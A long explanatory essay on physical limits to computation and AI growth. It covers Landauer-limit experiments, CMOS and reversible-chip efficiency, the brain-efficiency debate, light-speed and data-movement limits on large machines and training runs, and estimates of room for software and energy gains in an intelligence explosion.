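The first direct test dates from 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The memory was a glass bead, two micrometres wide, in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, which created two traps with an energy barrier between them. The bead represented 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. At high laser power the barrier was more than 8 kT, and the bead would cross it by chance only about once in 3,000 seconds.

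To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT and then moved the whole water cell, so that the flow pushed the bead to the left with steadily growing force. After a time τ, between 5 and 40 seconds, they stopped pushing and raised the barrier again. The bead nearly always ended on the left, wherever it had started. A camera recorded its path, from which they calculated the heat, and they repeated each setting a few hundred times. The average heat followed

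Q = kT ln 2 + B/τ,

with B at about 8 kT-seconds. By this formula an erasure in 5 seconds releases 2.3 kT and one in 30 seconds about 1 kT. When they let the data choose the first term as well, it came out at 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69. Some individual runs released less than the limit, and a few even absorbed heat, because random kicks from the water did part of the pushing. The limit holds only on average.

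The measurements were uncertain by about 0.15 kT, and these averages include only the runs in which the bead ended in the correct trap. At the slowest setting, about 20% of runs failed. The average over all runs at that setting, including the failures, was 0.26 kT, which is below kT ln 2 but above the minimum of 0.19 kT for erasure at that success rate.

Later experiments used very different kinds of memory. Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, tested tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical device. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) reports good agreement in a micromechanical system. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) lists a test on a single atom and an experiment that moved charge through a resistor without erasing any information.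 The resistor experiment released much less heat than kT ln 2, as expected if the minimum applies to erasure and not to computation in general.

A 2026 experiment came close to the limit at much higher speed, but it did not measure an erasure. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film at 4.2 kelvin. They estimate that it can operate 150,000 times a second at about five times the limit. JNS's *Israeli research could pave way for more energy-efficient computing* explains that they measured the energy loss while an alternating force rocked the vortex, and used simulations to relate this to erasure. One of the three referees opposed publication, partly because the team had inferred the work instead of observing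 it.

Cooling removes much of the practical advantage because a refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves. The vortex would therefore still use at least five times as much energy as the room-temperature limit.

### Why real switches pay more

The term B/τ in the bead experiment comes mainly from friction. Dragging an object a distance d through a fluid in time τ releases about γd²/τ of heat, where γ measures the friction. For a two-micrometre bead in water moving one micrometre, γd² is about 5 kT-seconds, not far from the measured 8. A smaller object moving a shorter distance can therefore finish much sooner while releasing the same amount of heat. The vortex completes a cycle in seven millionths of a second. *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2015), a review, reports that erasure can reach the limit in a finite time if one accepts exponentially rare errors. Every known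 device uses more energy when it runs faster, but how much more varies between devices.

Reliability takes more energy for a different reason. A bit in a chip is a charge on a small capacitor, formed by a wire and the transistor gates it leads to. With capacitance C and voltage V, the stored energy is ½CV², which has to be many times kT or thermal noise will flip the bit. When a transistor suddenly connects the capacitor to its supply, the supply delivers CV². Half reaches the capacitor and the other half heats the circuit, however low the resistance is. When the bit changes back, the stored half turns into heat as well. The chip therefore dissipates all the energy that made the bit reliable, although the thermodynamic minimum is only kT ln 2.

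*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives figures for the energy used by modern processors, almost all of which are built from CMOS transistors. Switching one logic gate takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, at least 35,000 times the Landauer limit. A 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules, and fetching a single bit from external memory takes over 30 times as much.

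### The room left

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far energy efficiency can improve. At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. They assume that an operation on eight-bit numbers erases about ten bits, eight because two numbers go in and one comes out, and a couple more for intermediate steps. This makes the ceiling 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They estimate that the chips of early 2025 achieve about 10^13, which leaves room for roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

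The figure still holds at the end of 2026, when a Rubin GPU performs 9.7 × 10^12 eight-bit FLOP per joule. But ten erasures per operation is a generous assumption, because ordinary logic discards information at nearly every gate. If an eight-bit multiplication takes 100 gates and each loses about one bit, the room for improvement shrinks to 5.5 orders of magnitude. A circuit could get down to ten erasures only by undoing its intermediate steps, which would already make it partly reversible.

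Davidson and colleagues attribute about two of the 6.5 orders of magnitude to present chip technology, a figure they take from Ho and colleagues. That study adds up the energy that a processor needs for a four-bit operation, the cheapest kind in common use:

energy = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per metre × V²).

Leakage was too small to matter. For everything else, the study uses a range from the best engineers might achieve to a more cautious figure.

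| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 joules | 10^-18 joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 farads | 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The lowest number of switches is based on a bare four-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in a typical operation. The highest allows for the control circuits of a real chip. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction. Even at this ceiling, each operation would use about 70,000 times kT ln 2, because it involves hundreds of switches, each with a barrier far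 above the minimum, and the wires between them.

Ho and colleagues compared this ceiling with the H100's efficiency at 16 bits. Multiplying numbers with four times as many digits takes about 16 times as much work, so the ceiling falls to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. Their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. The table applies the same method to Rubin.

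| Precision | Ceiling, FLOP per joule | H100, FLOP per joule | Room above the H100 | Rubin, FLOP per joule | Room above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207 times | 2.2 × 10^12 | 130 times |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^12 | 410 times | 9.7 × 10^12 | 120 times |
| 4-bit (the H100 has to use 8-bit) | 4.7 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^12 | 1,600 times | 1.9 × 10^13 | 240 times |

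So about two orders of magnitude remain, or seven to eight doublings, which would take 14 to 16 years at the historical pace of 40% a year. Loosemore's thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, so better transistors alone would probably fall a little short. Using four to eight times as much electricity would make up the difference.

This ceiling is a practical limit for digital logic that stores bits as charge, keeps memory separate from arithmetic and wastes the stored energy at each switch. Recovering that energy could bring the largest gains.

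### Computing without erasing

Landauer considered a machine that kept a record of every step so that it never had to erase anything. The record would soon fill the memory, and clearing it would use up all the energy saved. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), he gave up on the idea, but a younger colleague, Charles Bennett, found a way around the problem in 1973.

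Bennett's method needs gates that can run backward. One is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which are still there. Applying the gate again restores the 0. A program built from such gates has three stages:

1. It runs forward and keeps all its intermediate results.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory. This merges no states, so it has no minimum cost.
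3. It runs backward, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value without erasing it.

The third stage clears the intermediate results, leaving only the input and the answer. Until then, those results take up a great deal of memory. The method also takes about twice as long as an ordinary computation.

In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by running more steps. A machine running a million-step program can work in a thousand stretches of a thousand steps, instead of recording all million. After each stretch it saves its current state and runs the stretch backward to clear the record. When it has copied the answer, it removes the saved states in the same way, in reverse order. This takes about four million steps but needs room for only a thousand saved states and a thousand recorded steps. But each saved state is a full copy of the working memory, so the method helps less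 with programs that use a lot of memory.

The possible saving for AI is very large. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, but the result has only 10^8 numbers, or 8 × 10^8 bits at eight bits each. A reversible machine that uncomputed everything else would eventually have to erase about 0.0004 bits per FLOP, 1/25,000 of the ten bits that Davidson and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that reversible computing could exceed their ceiling. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that physicists know of no fundamental lower bound on the energy a reversible gate loses.

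### The price in speed and size

Reversible logic saves little energy if the circuit still wastes ½CV² at every switch. The remedy is adiabatic switching, in which the supply voltage rises and falls gradually. If a charge of CV flows through a resistance R at a steady rate for a time τ, it releases

(RC/τ) × CV²

of heat, so taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth. The supply recovers the rest when the voltage falls. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a program that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, likewise reports that speed trades for energy roughly one for one. Slowing down stops helping at some point, because transistors leak all the time and a longer operation leaks more.

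Running a reversible chip at half speed halves both the energy per operation and the number of operations per second, so the chip uses a quarter of the power. Two such chips can do the work of one full-speed chip with half the power. Quanta Magazine points out that this suits AI, because AI work divides easily among many processors. In a task where each step depends on the one before, adding chips can't make up for the lower speed.

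Running reversible chips slowly requires more of them, and chips cost more than electricity. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If a reversible chip had the same price and the same efficiency at full speed, using two at half speed would save $1,500 in electricity but cost another $30,000. Selling chips at manufacturing cost would not change this. If the chips and the electricity for a given amount of work each cost one unit, using N times as many chips, each running N times more slowly, would cost N + 1/N, which is lowest when N is 1. For a hundredfold slowdown to be the cheapest choice, the electricity would have to cost 10,000 times as much as the chips. The case for reversible computing is therefore much stronger if its chips are already more efficient at ordinary speeds, or if no more power is available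 at any price.

Reversible logic is also better where heat is the constraint. A hundred stacked layers of it, each running at a tenth of full speed, give off as much heat as a single layer at full speed but do ten times as much work. Unlike ordinary logic, reversible logic would therefore allow more computation in a given volume as layers are added, but the amount would grow only as the square root of the number of layers.

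Reversible circuits also need extra wires for bits that an ordinary circuit would discard, and extra time to uncompute those bits. *RENESIS* weighs this overhead against the energy saved for each design. The power supply limits the saving too. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* notes that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and that the saving comes from the energy the supply recovers. A supply that recovered 99% of the energy would limit the saving to a factor of 100, even if the logic itself lost none.

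### The first chips

About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, including one at MIT in the 1990s. The most advanced one with published results is Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing. It combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that swings the voltage up and down like a pendulum. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

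Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that Vaire made the chip in an old 22-nanometre process and ran it at 500 megahertz. The energy-recovery factor was 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Any factor above 1 is a net gain, and 1.41 corresponds to the 30% saving. Vaire co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and put more effort into the power supply, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance.

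Ice River shows that a working chip can recover more energy than its extra circuitry uses, which was not certain beforehand. But its factor of 1.41 is only half a doubling. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of up to 4,000 times, or 12 doublings, and reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. In 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. Adiabatic logic will probably help first in devices where power is scarce and speed matters little.

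### How close is the brain to the limit?

Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows is easy to reproduce. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and each requires ten erasures, then at 10 watts, the power Cannell assumes, it uses about 340,000 times the minimum energy. At 20 watts, the figure in Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, the ratio is about 670,000. The least certain input is the number of FLOPs. Chiel and colleagues warn that the brain's efficiency may remain unknown until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP. A rate of 10^16 FLOP per second would make both ratios ten times smaller.

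Cannell reaches a very different result in *Brain Efficiency* because he uses a higher minimum. He first accounts for reliability. Like Zhirnov and colleagues, he treats the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, as the energy of a bit that is wrong half the time. An energy barrier of 0.1 electronvolts fails about 2% of the time, while one of 1 electronvolt fails about twice in 10^17 attempts. Cannell therefore allows about 1 electronvolt per reliable bit, about 50 times the Landauer limit.

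DaemonicSigil objects in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that this is the energy needed to hold a bit, and that a machine can recover most of it when it erases the bit. DaemonicSigil is right about the physics. Bérut and colleagues' bead sat behind a barrier of more than 8 kT, yet a slow erasure released only about 1 kT. Cannell replies that he meant only conventional computers, which do lose all of the energy, and accepts that he should have said so more consistently. He is right about today's chips, but this makes his figure a practical limit rather than a physical one.

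Synapses, the connections between neurons, use analog signals, which represent a value by the number of charged particles. Because of random noise, precision requires many particles. Cannell estimates that the equivalent of an eight-bit multiplication takes about 100,000, which DaemonicSigil reads as about 6,000 electronvolts. DaemonicSigil answers that a machine could multiply digitally using less than 0.32 electronvolts, the energy needed to erase two eight-bit inputs.

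That figure is too low for a conventional circuit because it leaves out the information erased in intermediate steps. Scaling up Ho and colleagues' four-bit multiplier to eight bits gives about 1,500 transistors. At Cannell's 1 electronvolt each, they would use up to 1,500 electronvolts, a quarter of his estimate for the synapse. But he also expects each transistor to need perhaps ten of the shortest possible pieces of wire, each using another electronvolt. That adds 15,000 electronvolts, which makes the synapse look efficient again. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how much energy a wire must use.

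### What a wire has to cost

Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiles about one nanometre long, roughly an electron's wavelength at these energies. Each tile loses up to 1 electronvolt when it passes a bit to the next. Sending one bit one millimetre therefore takes about 10^-13 joules, which he considers an excellent fit to real wires.

DaemonicSigil replies that moving a bit does not erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving it. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. This answers the question in principle, but a chip cannot send its signals that way. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who writes about AI safety, makes a more useful objection in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. He argues that the tile model misdescribes wires. He considers a wire 100 micrometres long whose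 voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. Light travels three centimetres in that time, 300 times the length of the wire, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. The wire therefore does not hold a chain of separate bits that each tile must copy or erase.

Byrnes explains the loss by the energy needed to charge the wire, which is proportional to CV². Ho and colleagues give a typical capacitance of 2 × 10^-13 farads per millimetre. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging a millimetre of wire takes

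(2 × 10^-13) × 0.7² ≈ 10^-13 joules,

the same as Cannell's figure. The agreement with real wires is therefore no evidence for the tile model, because the standard formula fits just as well. The two differ at lower voltages. At 0.1 volts Cannell expects a tenth of the loss, while the standard formula gives a fiftieth.

Byrnes estimates that a 0.7-millivolt signal would stand out from the noise in a wire. Chips use about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch reliably. Since the energy loss grows as the square of the voltage, wires lose roughly half a million times more energy than they have to. Engineers could avoid this with tiny converters that raise the voltage at each transistor, or with a switch that responds to a millivolt. Laboratories have demonstrated some of the components, but Byrnes doesn't expect commercial versions soon. He agrees with Cannell that light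 signals and superconductors won't soon replace most of the wiring on a chip.

Byrnes explains wires better than Cannell does, and Cannell's minimum energy per nanometre is not a law of physics. But Cannell's practical conclusion still holds up fairly well. Using the standard formula, Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips can reach at most 1.2 × 10^15 eight-bit FLOP per joule. Hutter cites estimates of 10^14 to 10^15 for the brain. The best conventional chip would then be between 1.2 and 12 times as efficient as the brain, which is close to Cannell's factor of ten. So Yudkowsky can be right about thermodynamics even if Cannell is approximately right about the hardware that engineers know how to build.

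Cannell's estimate also takes the brain's size as given. He thinks the brain is probably about ten times wider than it needs to be. A machine a tenth as wide would have wires a tenth as long, so by his own accounting it would lose less energy in them, though its heat would have to escape through a hundredth of the surface area.

In the same exchange, Cannell set reversible computing aside because hardly anyone worked on it except Michael Frank and a few graduate students. Frank has since joined Vaire and helped build Ice River. Cannell's argument that the brain's efficiency implies a slower takeoff now depends partly on how long reversible chips take to become competitive.

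## Whether a limit per unit volume limits intelligence

Physics limits how fast a kilogram of matter can compute and how much information a litre can store. Someone who reaches such a limit can still use more matter and space, collect more energy or write better software. These options run out too, but a limit per kilogram or per litre isn't enough to work out when.

### More volume and longer delays

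By Roberts's calculation, gravity would allow about 10^37 GPUs in one place, so a builder has plenty of room to expand. But the parts of a larger machine are farther apart, and signals between them cannot travel faster than light. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this problem with the ratio

S = L/vt,

where L is the machine's size, v is the speed of its signals and t is the time one step takes. S is roughly the number of steps a part of the machine could take while it waits for a signal from the far side. A brain is about 0.1 metres across, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second and a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, so S is about 1. The table gives the same ratio for machines whose processors take two billion steps per second and whose signals travel at the speed of light.

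| Machine | Width | Time for light to cross | Steps in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU chip | 2.8 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.2 |
| Large data centre | 300 m | 1 microsecond | 2,000 |
| Planet-sized computer | 18,000 km | 0.06 seconds | 120 million |
| Shell around the Sun at Earth's distance | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 2 × 10^12 |

The planet-sized computer is Sandberg's "Jupiter brain", a thought experiment that he named Zeus. It is a ball of diamond-like material with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth and a radius of 9,000 kilometres. If the radius were about 9,800 kilometres, the pressure at the centre would break the bonds in diamond. The processors, each 0.3 millimetres across, form a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface, because the wiring takes up 2,200 times as much room as the processors. Sandberg says there are 5 × 10^37 processors, but the layer has room for only about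 5 × 10^28.

If each of those processors takes a step every picosecond, together they take 5 × 10^40 steps per second. A signal between two typical processors takes 0.04 seconds, long enough for each to take 40 billion steps. If every step of a calculation needed a result from a distant processor, the calculation would run at only 25 steps per second. Adding volume lets a machine do more work in total, but it doesn't speed up a single line of thought, and it slows down one that has to run through the whole machine.

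How much a limit per unit volume matters depends on the task. In his 2018 paper, Sandberg compares the total number of steps in a calculation with its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. One processor needs about a billion steps to add a billion numbers, but enough processors can do it in 30 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. Predicting the paths of three bodies that attract each other by gravity can't be divided up this way, because each moment depends on the one before. Most work lies in between. Under Amdahl's law, if 1% of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole job more than 100 times faster.

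Even the addition is slow on a planet-sized machine if every round involves a long-distance signal. Thirty rounds would take 1.2 seconds, while a single processor doing one addition per picosecond could finish the whole sum in a thousandth of a second. A sensible programmer would first add numbers stored near each other and send only the subtotals over long distances.

Sandberg expects very large minds to work in a similar way. The human brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, but people can react faster because low-level systems handle most of the processing locally, and slower, higher-level ones step in when needed. A larger mind could have more levels. He estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be 30,000 kilometres wide before light delay slowed it down. At a thousand times that speed, the maximum width falls to 30 kilometres, and at a million times,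 to 30 metres.

A planet-sized machine could therefore hold a civilization of fast minds more easily than one fast mind of planetary size. Hutter is unsure how much more intelligent such a civilization would be than its members. A larger society may invent more per year, but he sees no clear sign that decisions improve as more individuals take part.

Heat limits a compact machine at a smaller size than delay does. Sandberg's formula gives the maximum radius of a solid ball that cools only by radiating from its surface. At 1,000 kelvin, that radius is 170 kilometres divided by the number of watts the ball gives off per cubic metre. The GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack give off about 78,000 watts per cubic metre of rack, so a ball of such racks could be only 2.2 metres in radius. Pumped coolant and large radiators would allow a bigger machine, but they take up space and lengthen the delays. Zeus avoids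 the problem by running at 4 kelvin and erasing almost no bits. It can radiate 10 billion watts, which lets it erase one bit for every 200 million steps its processors take.

### Delay in the largest training runs

AI developers could run into delay long before anyone builds a planet-sized computer. During training, each batch of text passes through the model's layers in order, corrections pass back in reverse order, and the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) change slightly before the next batch begins. Extra GPUs can share the work within a layer or a batch, but the layers and batches must still be processed in sequence.

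Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate how large a three-month training run can become. They found that even the smallest matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA A100 takes about 4.5 microseconds, and they double this to allow for the network. Their typical model has 100 blocks, each with two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. A batch therefore needs 400 multiplications in a row, which take at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months have room for at most

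(7.9 × 10^6 seconds) ÷ (3.6 × 10^-3 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10^9 batches.

At four million tokens (words or word fragments) per batch, the model can learn from 8.8 × 10^15 tokens. Training uses computation most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the model would have 4.4 × 10^14 parameters. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, which comes to 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP, and more GPUs would not help beyond that point.

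The amount of data moving between chips becomes a problem earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with ordinary networks, GPUs start to spend much more time idle at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and it puts the upper threshold at 2 × 10^31. If training runs kept growing 4.2 times as large each year, as they did in 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected developers to reach the lower threshold in about three years and the upper one in about seven.

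Both the number of tokens and the size of the model depend on the delay, so a tenfold shorter delay raises the upper limit a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that hardware like today's can do better than that. Light takes a microsecond to cross a 300-metre data centre, about a ninth of the delay they assume, so this practical limit is unusually close to a physical one. Training for a year instead of three months would raise the upper limit sixteenfold. Larger batches would also raise it, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves each update, and researchers disagree about how fast that size grows as models get better. Models with fewer, wider layers might raise it too, but there is little research on how well they would learn.

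The limit is high, since a run of 10^31 FLOP uses ten million times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. The limit applies to training a single model by current methods, and does not restrict how many copies of the finished model can work at once.

### More energy

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far chip production could grow before energy ran out. In early 2025, they estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. They also estimate that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add roughly another nine.

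These limits are high. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, and 3,000 times as much is a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so even perfect solar panels would have to cover much of the planet to supply it. But exponential growth would reach these limits quickly. If AI's power use tripled every year, as leading companies' use does now, it would rise by five orders of magnitude in about ten years and by all 14 in under 30.

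Computers that ran on the Sun's whole output would also be far apart. Sandberg describes a swarm of them surrounding the Sun at Earth's distance. The swarm could erase about 8 × 10^45 bits per second, 30 trillion times as many as Zeus, but a signal between two typical parts would take 11 minutes. The extra energy would support an enormous number of separate projects but do little for one that needed constant communication across the swarm.

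### How much room software has

Davidson and colleagues think better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. Halving the number of operations needed for a task counts as doubling effective compute.

Their estimate starts from the 10^24 FLOP in a human lifetime of learning. They compare this with the 10^29 FLOP they assume it will take to train a future model, which they call GPT-6. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software has room to improve by at least five orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain itself, because people spend only a small part of their time on focused study, could learn from better material, and have to share what they know through language. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude,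 with a midpoint of 13.

The first five orders of magnitude depend on a guess about the size of a training run. If developers could train an equally able model with 10^27 FLOP, only three of those five would remain. The other 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are even less certain. Davidson and Tom Houlden used a similar range in their 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They estimated that better data would improve learning by a factor of at least 3 and plausibly 300, and that fundamental changes to the brain's learning algorithm would contribute a factor of 3 to 30.

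In the online discussion, a critic asked why these factors could not be 3 million, since known physical limits barely restrict them. Davidson replied that he had asked people in interviews to guess the sizes of possible improvements, and agreed that the range should be much wider. The low end of the total is the product of all the low guesses, and the high end is the product of all the high ones. The paper lowers the high end from 12 to 10 in case it counts some gains twice. The same change would lower the midpoint of 13 to 12.

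So the 13 orders of magnitude are an informed guess, and there is no firmer figure from physics. Sandberg thinks it is harder to estimate how far algorithms are from their limits than how far computers are from physical limits, because real problems are rarely well defined. His example is 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle that computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution. But programs solve many practical cases well enough that engineers use them to design circuits.

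### Cannell on sudden software gains

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that software is unlikely to improve suddenly by many orders of magnitude. Evolution searched through neural circuit designs for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar ones in distant lineages. AI researchers searched faster and also ended up with neural networks. A far better design would have to be one that both searches missed, and it would have to run well on chips built for the current approach.

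Cannell also argues from the history of video games. Each new generation of hardware allowed better games, but programmers soon learned to get the most from it, and no engineer is likely to make an Atari 2600 run a modern 3D game engine. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell answers that it used 5,000 specialized chips to play far more games than a person could in a lifetime, and learned no more from each game than a person does.

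Like his argument about hardware, this one mainly counts against a jump within days. Software could still gain 13 orders of magnitude over decades through many ordinary improvements, without anyone finding a hidden design. Brains are also made of slow cells and evolved to run on little energy, so their designs may not be the best ones for a data centre.

### What measured progress suggests

A 2024 study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that pace, a gain of 13 orders of magnitude would take 33 years. AI systems could shorten this by doing research faster than people, provided that the gains come from research.

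Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that many algorithmic improvements also depend on bigger computers. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Even after allowing for untested methods, the researchers estimated that the total gain for small models was below a factor of 100.

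Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. In the experiments it was 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 350 times at the scale of 2023, a long way from their largest model, which had only 29 million parameters. If the extrapolation is right, an AI that improved its software on a fixed stock of chips would gain less from new algorithms than the historical rate suggests.

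Estimates for more recent models are higher but imprecise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency increases four- to eightfold each year, based on two generations of Meta's LLaMA models. One of its estimates has an uncertainty range of 1 to 10.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether software progress could keep accelerating without adding chips or human researchers. AI would have to take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work didn't hold back progress. It would also have to get more research out of each chip, since otherwise the same AI workforce would be spread over more tasks. In the model, progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both AI's efficiency and the research that would be possible with unlimited AI labour.

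Tadepalli estimates that doubling effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, which barely meets the first condition. The second is easily met. But the inputs are uncertain. When Tadepalli drew them at random from plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations. That figure depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not a forecast. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

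Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments and training. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper, uses two models to examine whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computation. Labour is a good substitute in one model but hardly a substitute at all in the other, which takes into account that leading experiments keep getting bigger. Tadepalli's model also has no ceiling on software, so an explosion that starts in it goes on to infinity. It can help predict whether progress will accelerate, but it doesn't support the figure of 13 or any other limit.

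### Adding up the room

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) classifies explosions by what AI has to improve. Its totals combine the software and production figures with about six orders of magnitude for chip efficiency.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software only | 13 |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | 13 + 6 = 19 |
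| Full-stack, with energy captured on Earth | Software, chip technology and chip production | 19 + 5 = 24 |
| Full-stack, with all the Sun's energy | The same | 24 + 9 = 33 |

The last total refers to the effective compute of the whole AI industry. It equals the gap between a Rubin rack and Lloyd's ultimate limit only by coincidence, since that gap is in speed per kilogram.

Davidson and colleagues call their estimates rough, and adding them up assumes that a gain in one area doesn't change the room for improvement in the others. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest this assumption is wrong for software and computing power. Still, the conclusion that a lot of room remains doesn't depend on an accurate total. Even without software gains, better chips and Earth-based energy would provide 11 orders of magnitude, and a thousandfold increase takes three. The case for a software-only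 explosion is much more sensitive to error, because it depends entirely on the least certain estimate.

### Whether intelligence has a maximum

All these totals measure computation, but intelligence might have a maximum of its own. Nobody can improve on perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Searching every line of play to the end would give perfect play at chess too, but no practical computer could finish the search. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player, and harder games are easy to invent. Players of such games can keep getting closer to the maximum without ever reaching it.

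Hutter applies the same idea to intelligence in general. He scores agents from 0 to 1 on how well they achieve their goals, averaged over every environment they might face, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but a better machine can come closer to it.

By this measure, a finite computer has a maximum intelligence. A machine with B bits of memory can hold at most 2^B different programs, and at least one of them must score as high as any other. A limit on hardware per unit volume therefore limits intelligence if the total amount of hardware is also limited. But nobody knows how to find the best program or how far above a person it would score. Hutter doubts that people are already near the maximum but cannot rule it out. If they are, a machine with vastly more computation would be only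 somewhat more intelligent than a person.

A small rise in the score could also have large effects. Hutter compares this to a race, where a split second can decide who wins the whole prize. Small advantages also add up over a long contest. A player with a 51% chance of winning each point will win a match of 10,001 points about 98% of the time.

Long tasks magnify small differences even without an opponent. Suppose an AI has to complete 1,000 steps without a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes about one attempt in 23,000. At 99.9% it finishes 37% of attempts, and at 99.99% it finishes 90%. Going from 99% to 99.99% raises its accuracy on each step by less than one percentage point, but the longest task it can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to about 6,900. That length increases without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though accuracy on each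 step can never exceed 100%.
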